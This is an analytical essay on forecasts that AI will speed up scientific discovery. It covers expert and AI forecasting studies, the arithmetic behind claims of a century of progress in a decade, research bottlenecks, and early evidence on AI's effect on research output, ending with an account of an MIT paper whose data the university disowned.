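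Even a single outcome is some evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one forecast gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, a reader who had thought the 20% forecast four times as credible as the other should now think it only 1.6 times as credible, because the event was 2.5 times as probable under the 50% forecast.

The Navier–Stokes claim is more surprising than the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 suggests, because it came within a year of the survey. If the forecast meant the end of 2027 and the expert thought every month equally likely, the chance of success within that year was between 4% and 5%. But people now pick out this question because the outcome was surprising. With ten independent events at 10% each, there is a 65% chance that at least one happens.

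More results would provide stronger evidence. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance, two will happen on average, and the chance of six or more is below 1%. So six out of ten would be strong evidence that the forecasters had been too cautious. But LEAP's questions aren't independent. If AI progressed faster than the panel expected, the results for mathematics, papers and drugs would all be higher, and ten results might then provide little more evidence than two or three. This result also doesn't help to rank the groups, since experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the Millennium problems.

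### OpenAI's own forecast

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI systems to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, AI has exceeded the 2026 forecast, at least in mathematics, because a result that meets the terms of a Millennium problem is the kind of discovery OpenAI expected in 2028 or later. OpenAI has since published hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts.

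OpenAI gave no probability for this forecast, so nobody can compute a squared-error score for it. The company also didn't define "very small", and it's hard to imagine an outcome in 2026 that would have proved the forecast wrong. OpenAI also had unusual influence over the result, since it builds the systems, decides which problems they work on and chooses when to announce success. The forecast was accurate about the direction of progress but included few other testable claims.

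### Several years of AI progress in one

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the probability of a general speed-up. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI that does AI research could sharply accelerate further progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP's fourth survey, which later asked a larger panel about the same possibility.

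METR's researchers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines gains from better methods and more computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

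Fitting six years of growth in effective compute into two means tripling the exponent, a much bigger change than tripling the yearly factor. If effective compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have multiplied by 15,625 in six years. Matching that in two years would take 125-fold growth each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Supposing success on tasks that take a day made little difference, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

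The groups still disagreed about the consequences. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

With 18 people, one or two different answers could noticeably move a median. The experts weren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results only suggestive. The question may also be hard to resolve, because no single test works for both weak and very strong models. METR's definition therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge how much more valuable one model is than another. The forecasts are also about AI research, and a threefold acceleration there wouldn't necessarily bring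 three times as many discoveries in medicine or physics, where experiments take time.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might also forecast discoveries. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events in eight disciplines, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results are for events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

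The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, picked the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose an approach without options, its answers scored an average of 5.0 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for how closely they matched what the researchers had done. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would occur, it scored 49%, no better than a coin toss. Its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average, and all the other models' predictions were also too late.

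The yes-or-no questions are less like real forecasts than they sound. Wu and colleagues used a published finding as a "yes" and altered its claim to make a "no". In one pair, the finding was that certain drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine strengthen its pain relief without worsening its side effects on breathing and the heart. In the altered version, such drugs would not strengthen or prolong the pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered no to the real finding and yes to the altered one.

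GPT-5.4's stated reason for its first answer was that any result so new and narrow was unlikely to appear by the deadline. This reasoning is sensible in ordinary forecasting, where most specific results that someone might describe never appear, but it fails in CUSP because a large share of the questions describe results that did appear. The altered claims have a different weakness, because one paper with the opposite finding doesn't show that nobody reported the altered result.

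GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about events before its cutoff, although the answers could have been in its training data. Its failure on later events therefore can't be due only to the difficulty of prediction. It may not have learned or retained such fine details. Wu and colleagues scored the models on both the original and the negated form of each question, with a correction for bias towards one answer. Always answering no should score about 50% on that scale, so the 57% they give for that strategy, which every model fell below, is not a comparable baseline.

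The late forecast dates have a similar problem, because CUSP contains only events that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 thinks a result is equally likely to appear in any month of the next five years. Her best single guess is 30 months away. If the test includes the result only when it appears within the first seven months, her guess will always look at least 23 months late, even if she is perfectly calibrated. The earlier test of mathematical conjectures was biased in the same way, because it left out the ones nobody had proved.

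In a subset of 500 events, models did better when they could search the web for material from before their cutoff, but still did worse than models with unrestricted search. The gap between restricted and unrestricted search is stronger evidence of a real limit, because both groups answered the same questions.

The CUSP scores may already be out of date. The newest model in the published results is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses of how well AI systems forecast events in general, finds that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month. Running newer models on the same questions would show whether they are better at recognising the details of published findings. To test whether they can forecast discoveries, researchers would need to choose a list of open problems in advance and score the forecasts for all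 of them, including those that stay unsolved.

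## Could AI fit a century of discovery into a decade?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of a general speed-up in science. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made without it in the next 50 to 100 years, in both biology and medicine, into 5 to 10 years. That is about ten baseline years of progress in each calendar year, where a baseline year is the progress one year would have brought if research effort had kept to its old trend.

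### What the forecasts claim

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments. Millions of copies would run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

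Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that by January 2026 Amodei strongly believed it was a year or two away, but his essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, said it could take considerably longer. The essay also widened his forecast of a century of progress in a decade from biology to science and the economy, which he called likely if people manage the risks of AI.

People may disagree about when the decade started. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which is one of the abilities in Amodei's definition. But the definition also requires them to beat the most capable people at every kind of remote work.

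Some of his predictions go beyond what a century of the old trend would bring. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that the death rate has been dropping by about 2% a year. At that pace, it would fall by 87% in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95%. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Women in the longest-lived countries have gained 2.4 years of life expectancy a decade since 1840, and another century at that rate would add only 24 years.

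In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader forecast of a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They write that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Total effort would therefore grow far faster once AI labour rivals human labour.

The figure of 500 is a ratio of yearly percentage growth rates, which makes the gap look larger than a ratio of doubling times would. Forethought's summary of its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says AI labour grows more than twentyfold a year. At that rate it doubles about every 12 weeks, while something that grows by 5% a year doubles about every 14 years.

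The forecast depends mainly on whether AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. According to a post on the forum LessWrong announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if AI can do this, the forecast holds even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, developers stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly.

### How much research effort would a century take?

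Suppose progress depends only on cumulative effort, which has long been growing at a rate *g* (compounded continuously). Set today's total at 1. On the old trend, the total would reach *e*^(*gT*) after *T* years, so the effort added in those years is *e*^(*gT*) − 1. If AI multiplies effort by *m* throughout, the total instead reaches 1 + *m*(*e*^(*gT*) − 1). The old trend would have reached that total after *Y* years, where

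*Y* = ln(1 + *m*(*e*^(*gT*) − 1)) / *g*

*Y* is the number of years of progress on the old trend that fit into *T* calendar years. With *g* = 4% and *T* = 10, tenfold effort multiplies the cumulative total by 5.9, which would take about 44 years on the old trend. A century on the old trend multiplies the total by about 55. Matching that in a decade would require about 109 times the old trend's effort in every year.

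The table gives the number of baseline years that fit into a decade for several old growth rates.

| Effort multiplied by | Effort was growing 2% a year | 4% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 58 | 44 | 40 |
| 30 | 102 | 69 | 60 |
| 100 | 157 | 98 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 155 | 130 |
| Multiple needed for a century | 29 | 109 | 227 |

Ten times the research effort would bring less than a century of discovery in a decade, because effort was already set to grow a lot on the old trend. At 4% a year, yearly research effort would have grown about 55-fold over the century. A century is therefore harder to compress in a field where effort was growing quickly. American drug firms' research spending grew by 7.5% a year, and at that rate, fitting a century into a decade would take about 1,300 times as much effort.

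The effort required also varies widely across the ranges in Amodei's forecast. At 4% growth, fitting 50 years of baseline progress into ten calendar years would take 13 times the effort, while fitting 100 years into five would take 242 times.

The formula works for a returns curve of any shape. Suppose returns are logarithmic and each doubling of cumulative effort adds 10 units of knowledge. A 5.9-fold rise in effort then adds about 26 units. If technology grows as the square root of cumulative effort, the same rise multiplies it by 2.4. In either case, the old trend would have taken 44 years to produce that gain, because cumulative effort would have taken that long to rise 5.9-fold. The curve's shape determines how much progress is made in a baseline year, so a century's worth could still be disappointing if returns are poor.

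The formula holds only if the extra effort is as useful as the old effort. It also treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten years, which ignores duplicated work.

The speedup from a single jump in effort fades. With *g* = 4%, a tenfold jump brings 44 baseline years of progress in the first decade, 20 in the second and 15 in the third. The pace eventually returns to one baseline year per calendar year, with science about 58 years ahead of the old trend. To sustain ten baseline years per calendar year, effort would have to jump tenfold and then grow by 49% a year, reaching almost 550 times today's level after a decade.

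So fast growth in AI labour matters more than its level on any one date. Forethought estimates that even if the pace of improvement halved, AI labour could overtake that of human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade, or about fourfold a year. If all of that labour counted as research effort, the formula would give a century of progress about five and a half years after AI matched human researchers, which would make the forecast look cautious. But research also needs laboratories, patients and time, and AI labour doesn't automatically provide more of them.

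### Steps that stay slow

Suppose a project takes 100 months, and 10 of them go to steps that nobody can speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 10 months. In general, if a share *s* of the time can't be reduced and the rest of the work goes *k* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. This speedup can never exceed 1/*s*. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

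| Share of time that can't be reduced | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) uses this limit to explain Amodei's forecast. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, research can speed up at most tenfold. Liang says this gives exactly the 5 to 10 years that Amodei predicted.

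The match is weaker than it looks because Liang assumes the 90/10 split without offering a measurement. If insight took 20% of the time, the limit would be a fivefold speed-up. Liang also describes a tenfold speed-up of the routine work as plausible, but that would make research only 5.3 times as fast overall, so a century of work would take 19 years. A tenfold speed-up overall would require the routine work to take no time.

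If research effort had been growing, making every project ten times faster wouldn't bring a century of progress in a decade. It would have the same effect as multiplying effort by ten. If effort had been growing at 4% a year, the decade would bring the progress that would otherwise take 44 years. To reach a century by speeding up projects alone, the slow steps could take up no more than about 0.9% of research time, or 3.5% if effort had been growing at 2%. The only way around this limit would be to run many more projects at once.

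Liang's model is mainly about how much human effort a task needs. Liang divides a task into decisions and assumes that a fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions and check the results, so human effort rises in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI gets. Liang's simulations show the same pattern, but Liang acknowledges that this is only because they use the same assumptions.

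Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if AI systems learn to do a task while working on it. It could also fail in mathematics, where software can check results. The Navier–Stokes proof may be an example, though the AI agents started from a method that people had developed. Liang also notes that even when insights have to come one at a time, a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could produce a year's worth of them in a few days.

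### Is insight the slow step?

Amodei thinks AI would help most with insight. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, they could come at least ten times as often.

He gives several reasons. A few people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the projects were small, so money wasn't the main constraint. And some of the discoveries could have come earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how to use it.

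The example is less convincing than he suggests. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s but didn't show until 2007 that the sequences were part of an immune system. They first needed more bacterial genomes to compare and experiments to work out what the sequences did. A cleverer researcher might have saved some of that time, but probably not all. Repeated success could also partly reflect the better equipment and funding that successful scientists receive.

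Amodei also argues that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time. If he's right, many AI researchers working at once could quickly use up a backlog of discoveries that people have overlooked. Nobody knows how large that backlog is, so a forecast based on it would have the same problem as Michelson's and Stent's, which also required knowing how much was left to find.

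### Experiments and clinical trials

Amodei accepts that experiments will limit the pace. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies months, and human studies years or even decades. He suggests that superintelligent theoretical physicists might not do drastically better than today's, because they would still lack data from particle accelerators, though they might speed up the construction of a larger accelerator.

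His main reply is that researchers can run experiments in parallel. He's very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, but he's open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Parallel work lets a field make more discoveries at once, but it doesn't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. If each round of experiments takes at least a year, a decade allows at most ten successive rounds, however many laboratories there are. Whether a century of discovery fits into a decade therefore depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, which could be short in some fields and long in others.

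Drug approvals give a sense of the scale. If the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 44 new drugs a year held for a century, 4,400 would be approved. Approving that many in a decade would mean 440 a year. At the current success rate of about 12%, about 3,700 drugs would have to enter trials each year, compared with about 370 now, so firms would need far more patients and doctors.

AI could help by choosing better drugs to test. If the success rate rose from 12% to 48%, the same number of trials would produce four times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or perhaps simulations, will predict more accurately how drugs work in people. Researchers would still have to check those predictions against human results before relying on them.

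He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. But a smaller trial isn't always much shorter, because doctors can't measure five-year survival in less than five years. A faster measure, such as the amount of cancer DNA in the blood, would shorten the trial only if it reliably predicted survival.

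Amodei points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines show how fast the process can be when governments, firms and regulators all want speed. But the trials were also unusually quick because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Treatments for ageing would take far longer to test, and Amodei concedes that scientists might find a way to double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing that they had.

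### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about the whole economy. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If tasks complement each other, making some almost free adds less to output than one might expect, because the remaining tasks still limit it. He thinks weak links delay the effects of AI more than they prevent them, since later systems may be able to do tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

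How much weak links matter depends on whether more of one input can make up for too little of another. Suppose AI makes researchers a million times as productive at 90% of their tasks. If the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, total output rises only tenfold. Under another formula economists often use, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to the power of its share, output rises by a factor of about 250,000. The results are much closer if AI makes researchers only ten times as productive at those tasks (factors of 5.3 and 7.9), so past data on modest changes may not be enough to determine which formula is right.

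People have tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as inconclusive. Medicine could be even harder to study because it has more kinds of input.

The history of computing is some evidence that weak links hold back growth. The number of transistors on a chip grew at the rate of Moore's law, rising about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. But American productivity growth didn't speed up over the long run, because building houses and caring for patients take more than cheap calculation. AI could be different if it performs a much wider range of tasks than earlier computers did.

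Amodei's essay includes a version of the weak-links argument. He notes that an air force without enough planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He is optimistic because he thinks AI will gradually find ways around these limits, for example by designing new experiments or helping to build new instruments. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long this would take. If it took 15 years, AI could still eventually have the effects Amodei predicts, but not within the decade.

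### Could more AI slow science down?

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI might even slow science down. Papers have multiplied without a matching rise in progress, so they doubt that producing papers is the bottleneck. If progress is limited by researchers' ability to check results and absorb new ideas, a large increase in AI-assisted papers could slow it further. They also worry that scientists will use AI to make good predictions from bad theories, and so be slower to replace them.

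The Millennium Prize proofs of autumn 2026 partly support this view, since people are still trying to review and understand them. But software checked the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which suggests AI can also relieve the pressure on reviewers. Checking a biology paper is harder to automate, because a computer can't tell whether someone mislabelled a sample. Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a real risk, but to show that science will slow down overall, they would need evidence that the harm exceeds the benefits.

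Others think that growth is limited mainly by how quickly people put ideas to use. The study by Fort and colleagues gives this view some support, because it found that American firms were getting more patents for their research money while growth was disappointing. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly expects slower progress from AI than Amodei does, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will be more of an obstacle.

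Business use of AI has so far had little measurable effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. These executives were describing systems much weaker than Amodei's "powerful AI", but if powerful AI takes decades to spread, it can't transform the economy within ten years.

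Slow adoption is a stronger objection to forecasts about wealth or health than to forecasts about knowledge. Scientists could understand a disease even if no hospital used the treatment. Amodei acknowledges that regulation and misplaced fears have held back technologies such as nuclear power, but he thinks medicine has an unusually good record, because doctors and patients generally use drugs once they are available. But many of his predictions, such as eliminating most cancer, are about outcomes that depend on adoption as well as discovery.

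### Can AI supply its own research effort?

The baseline-years formula shows that a lasting speed-up needs effort to keep growing quickly. Effort could do so if AI systems improve AI, making each generation better at developing the next. Neither century forecast depends on this feedback. Amodei expects it to happen but to matter less than people imagine, because other limits become more important as intelligence increases.

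Cunningham and colleagues studied when such feedback would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and computing power stay the same. For this to happen, AI must raise research productivity faster than ideas become harder to find. Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee that outcome, since even very capable systems could run into diminishing returns.

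Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- how much research effort rises, in effect, when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability) and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

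The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic staff said a later model made them about four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

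Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. With 9% a point, the product is about 0.56. Each improvement then leads to extra AI research that produces another improvement 56% as large, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times as large as it would be without feedback. If researchers were only twice as productive, it would be about 1.4 times as large. In both cases, steady acceleration would require people to keep adding researchers or computing power at an increasing rate.

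The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% figure. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but is probably getting stronger.

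Bottlenecks could weaken it again. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work apart from final training runs. More AI researchers would want to run more experiments, and local opposition has already led to some data centres being cancelled. Some improvements also have a natural limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts as AI speeds up one part of the work until another part holds it back.

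AI researchers have taken the possibility of much faster progress seriously for years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent gave explosive progress a 20% chance within two years of AI that could do every task better than people, and an 80% chance within thirty. These medians have hardly changed since 2016, so they don't seem to reflect the latest AI systems.

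Faster progress in AI also wouldn't speed up every science equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow progress is more likely to accelerate first, in subjects such as mathematics and software, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. Mathematicians could then get decades of new results in a few years, while medical researchers would still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

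## Has AI sped up discovery so far?

Scientists who use AI say it saves them a lot of time, and they publish more papers than colleagues who don't use it. There is much less evidence that they make more discoveries, except in mathematics, and it's too early to see much effect on medicine or the economy. The hardest part of measuring AI's effect at every stage is working out what would have happened without it.

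### Time saved on research tasks

Much of the evidence about everyday research comes from companies that sell AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. The scientists sent 580,186 messages about science between 20 August and 22 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, while requests for AI to do a whole piece of research by itself made up 0.4%.

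OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that eight kinds of research work would take, on average, 1.9 times as long without AI. For coding, they estimated nearly three times as long. About 45% said AI was less useful because they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

These people had applied for free access to AI and volunteered for a survey about it, and nobody timed their work. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts their estimates. He says in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

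METR's 2025 experiment supports him. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the same programmers might well be faster with them now, though they could still misjudge by how much.

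*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, 2026) found a smaller saving. It surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the same work would take about 47 hours without AI, or 1.2 times as long. This ratio may be lower than 1.9 partly because a scientist's week also includes teaching, meetings and laboratory work, which a chatbot hardly speeds up.

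The scientists in Google's survey said they put most of the time AI saved them back into research. But they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions. One would expect this if AI had sped up the early steps of research more than the later ones.

Records of AI use suggest which steps those might be, but they differ by product. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that 42% of scientific use in a sample of Google's Gemini conversations was for analysing and modelling data, and 14% was for communicating research. Reading and writing were the most common scientific uses of ChatGPT, while software development made up nearly 30% of the scientific use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These shares measure how often scientists use AI for each kind of work, not how much time it saves them.

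### What the scientists expect

OpenAI's survey is better known for finding that 98% of the scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The question was how much sooner AI would bring about an important discovery that would take ten years without it. The table converts their answers into speeds.

| How much sooner the discovery would come | Share of scientists | Speed compared with no AI |
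|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 years, or no sooner | 28% | less than 1.4 times |
| 3 to 6 years | 50% | 1.4 to 2.5 times |
| 7 to 10 years | 22% | at least 3.3 times |

Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade would correspond to a discovery coming nine years sooner. Most of these scientists expect much less, even though they are keen enough on AI to have applied for it. But they were answering a question about a single imagined discovery, and may not have had Amodei's "powerful AI" in mind. As EconoTimes points out, the study measured expectations and didn't establish that AI had sped up any discovery.

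The scientists surveyed also chose up to three things that hold their research back. About 52% chose a lack of time or staff, 44% a lack of money, and 26% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. AI can plausibly help with the lack of time or staff, but it could make the validation problem worse by producing more results to check.

### AI agents inside an AI company

OpenAI has also measured how well AI agents do its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

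These figures compare agents with earlier agents, so they show that AI is getting better at research tasks but not how much it speeds up research. If an agent fails more than half the time, someone has to notice the failures and redo the work, which can use up much of the time the successes save.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value their coding agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which would be about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Researchers were also asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. This is good evidence that research effort has risen sharply inside one company, but not that discoveries have increased.

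### More papers

If scientists put the time they save back into research, they should eventually produce more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), first published in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this increase on three large sites where scientists post manuscripts before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to infer who had started writing with AI, then compared those scientists' output with that of similar scientists who hadn't. The AI users posted about a third more manuscripts on the site that physicists and computer scientists use most, and over 50% more on the sites for biology and the social sciences.

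This is better evidence than asking people how productive they feel, but it isn't an experiment. Scientists may start using a writing tool just when they have several papers to finish, and someone who writes more abstracts has more chances to include the telltale wording.

Some of the extra papers probably benefit science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI lowers the barrier for scientists who aren't native English speakers, so some sound results may have reached readers sooner. AI users also drew on a wider range of earlier work. But reviewers now have more manuscripts to judge, and they can no longer treat polished, complex language as a rough sign of a good paper.

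Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. If reviewers check papers less carefully as a result, the number of published papers could rise faster than the number of reliable ones.

### A narrower range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from several eras of AI, so much of the measured effect comes from older machine-learning methods rather than chatbots. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

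AI probably didn't cause all of that difference. A scientist in a large, well-funded group has better access to data and computing power, and would probably publish more than average even without AI. The threefold figure is also far above the increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found when they followed scientists who started using AI writing tools, though the two studies cover different kinds of AI.

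The papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers, and prompted about 22% less interaction among the scientists who followed them up. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where it automates established work instead of opening new fields. The difference in range is small and doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed, but it matters for the returns curve. If returns diminish within each field and new fields make up for it, a tool that keeps researchers in old fields would bring less knowledge than you'd expect from the rise in papers.

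Chatbots could add to the problem, since 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring broad directions, but when working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that this will concentrate research on the same popular topics. Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

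Other counts show how far AI has spread, but not what it contributes. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a Stanford report's count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024.

### A parallel from software

Software developers took up AI earlier than most scientists, and their work leaves a better record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

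Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation for these numbers. If coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast without changing the rest of the work would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, testing it, and agreeing that it's ready. Developers may also have used AI to write more code than they needed, in which case coding activity wasn't a good measure of progress.

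Of the three, downloads come closest to measuring value, and they changed the least. The equivalent in science would be a large rise in analyses and drafts, a modest rise in papers, and little change in the number of results that other scientists find useful. Nobody has shown that science is following this pattern, but the studies of papers so far are consistent with it.

### The laboratory study that MIT disowned

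For about six months, a paper by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to provide much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in November 2024, described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for inventing materials to 1,018 of its scientists, team by team in random order. Supposedly, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents than those still waiting for it, and the company's product innovation rose by 17%.

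The paper appeared to follow the effect of AI from the laboratory to patents and new products, with a randomised comparison at each step. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, apparently because the top scientists were better at telling which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and newspapers reported its findings. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the work with the two economists, who took them to MIT. The university carried out a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from public view. The student was no longer at MIT. The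 university gave few details, citing student privacy laws.

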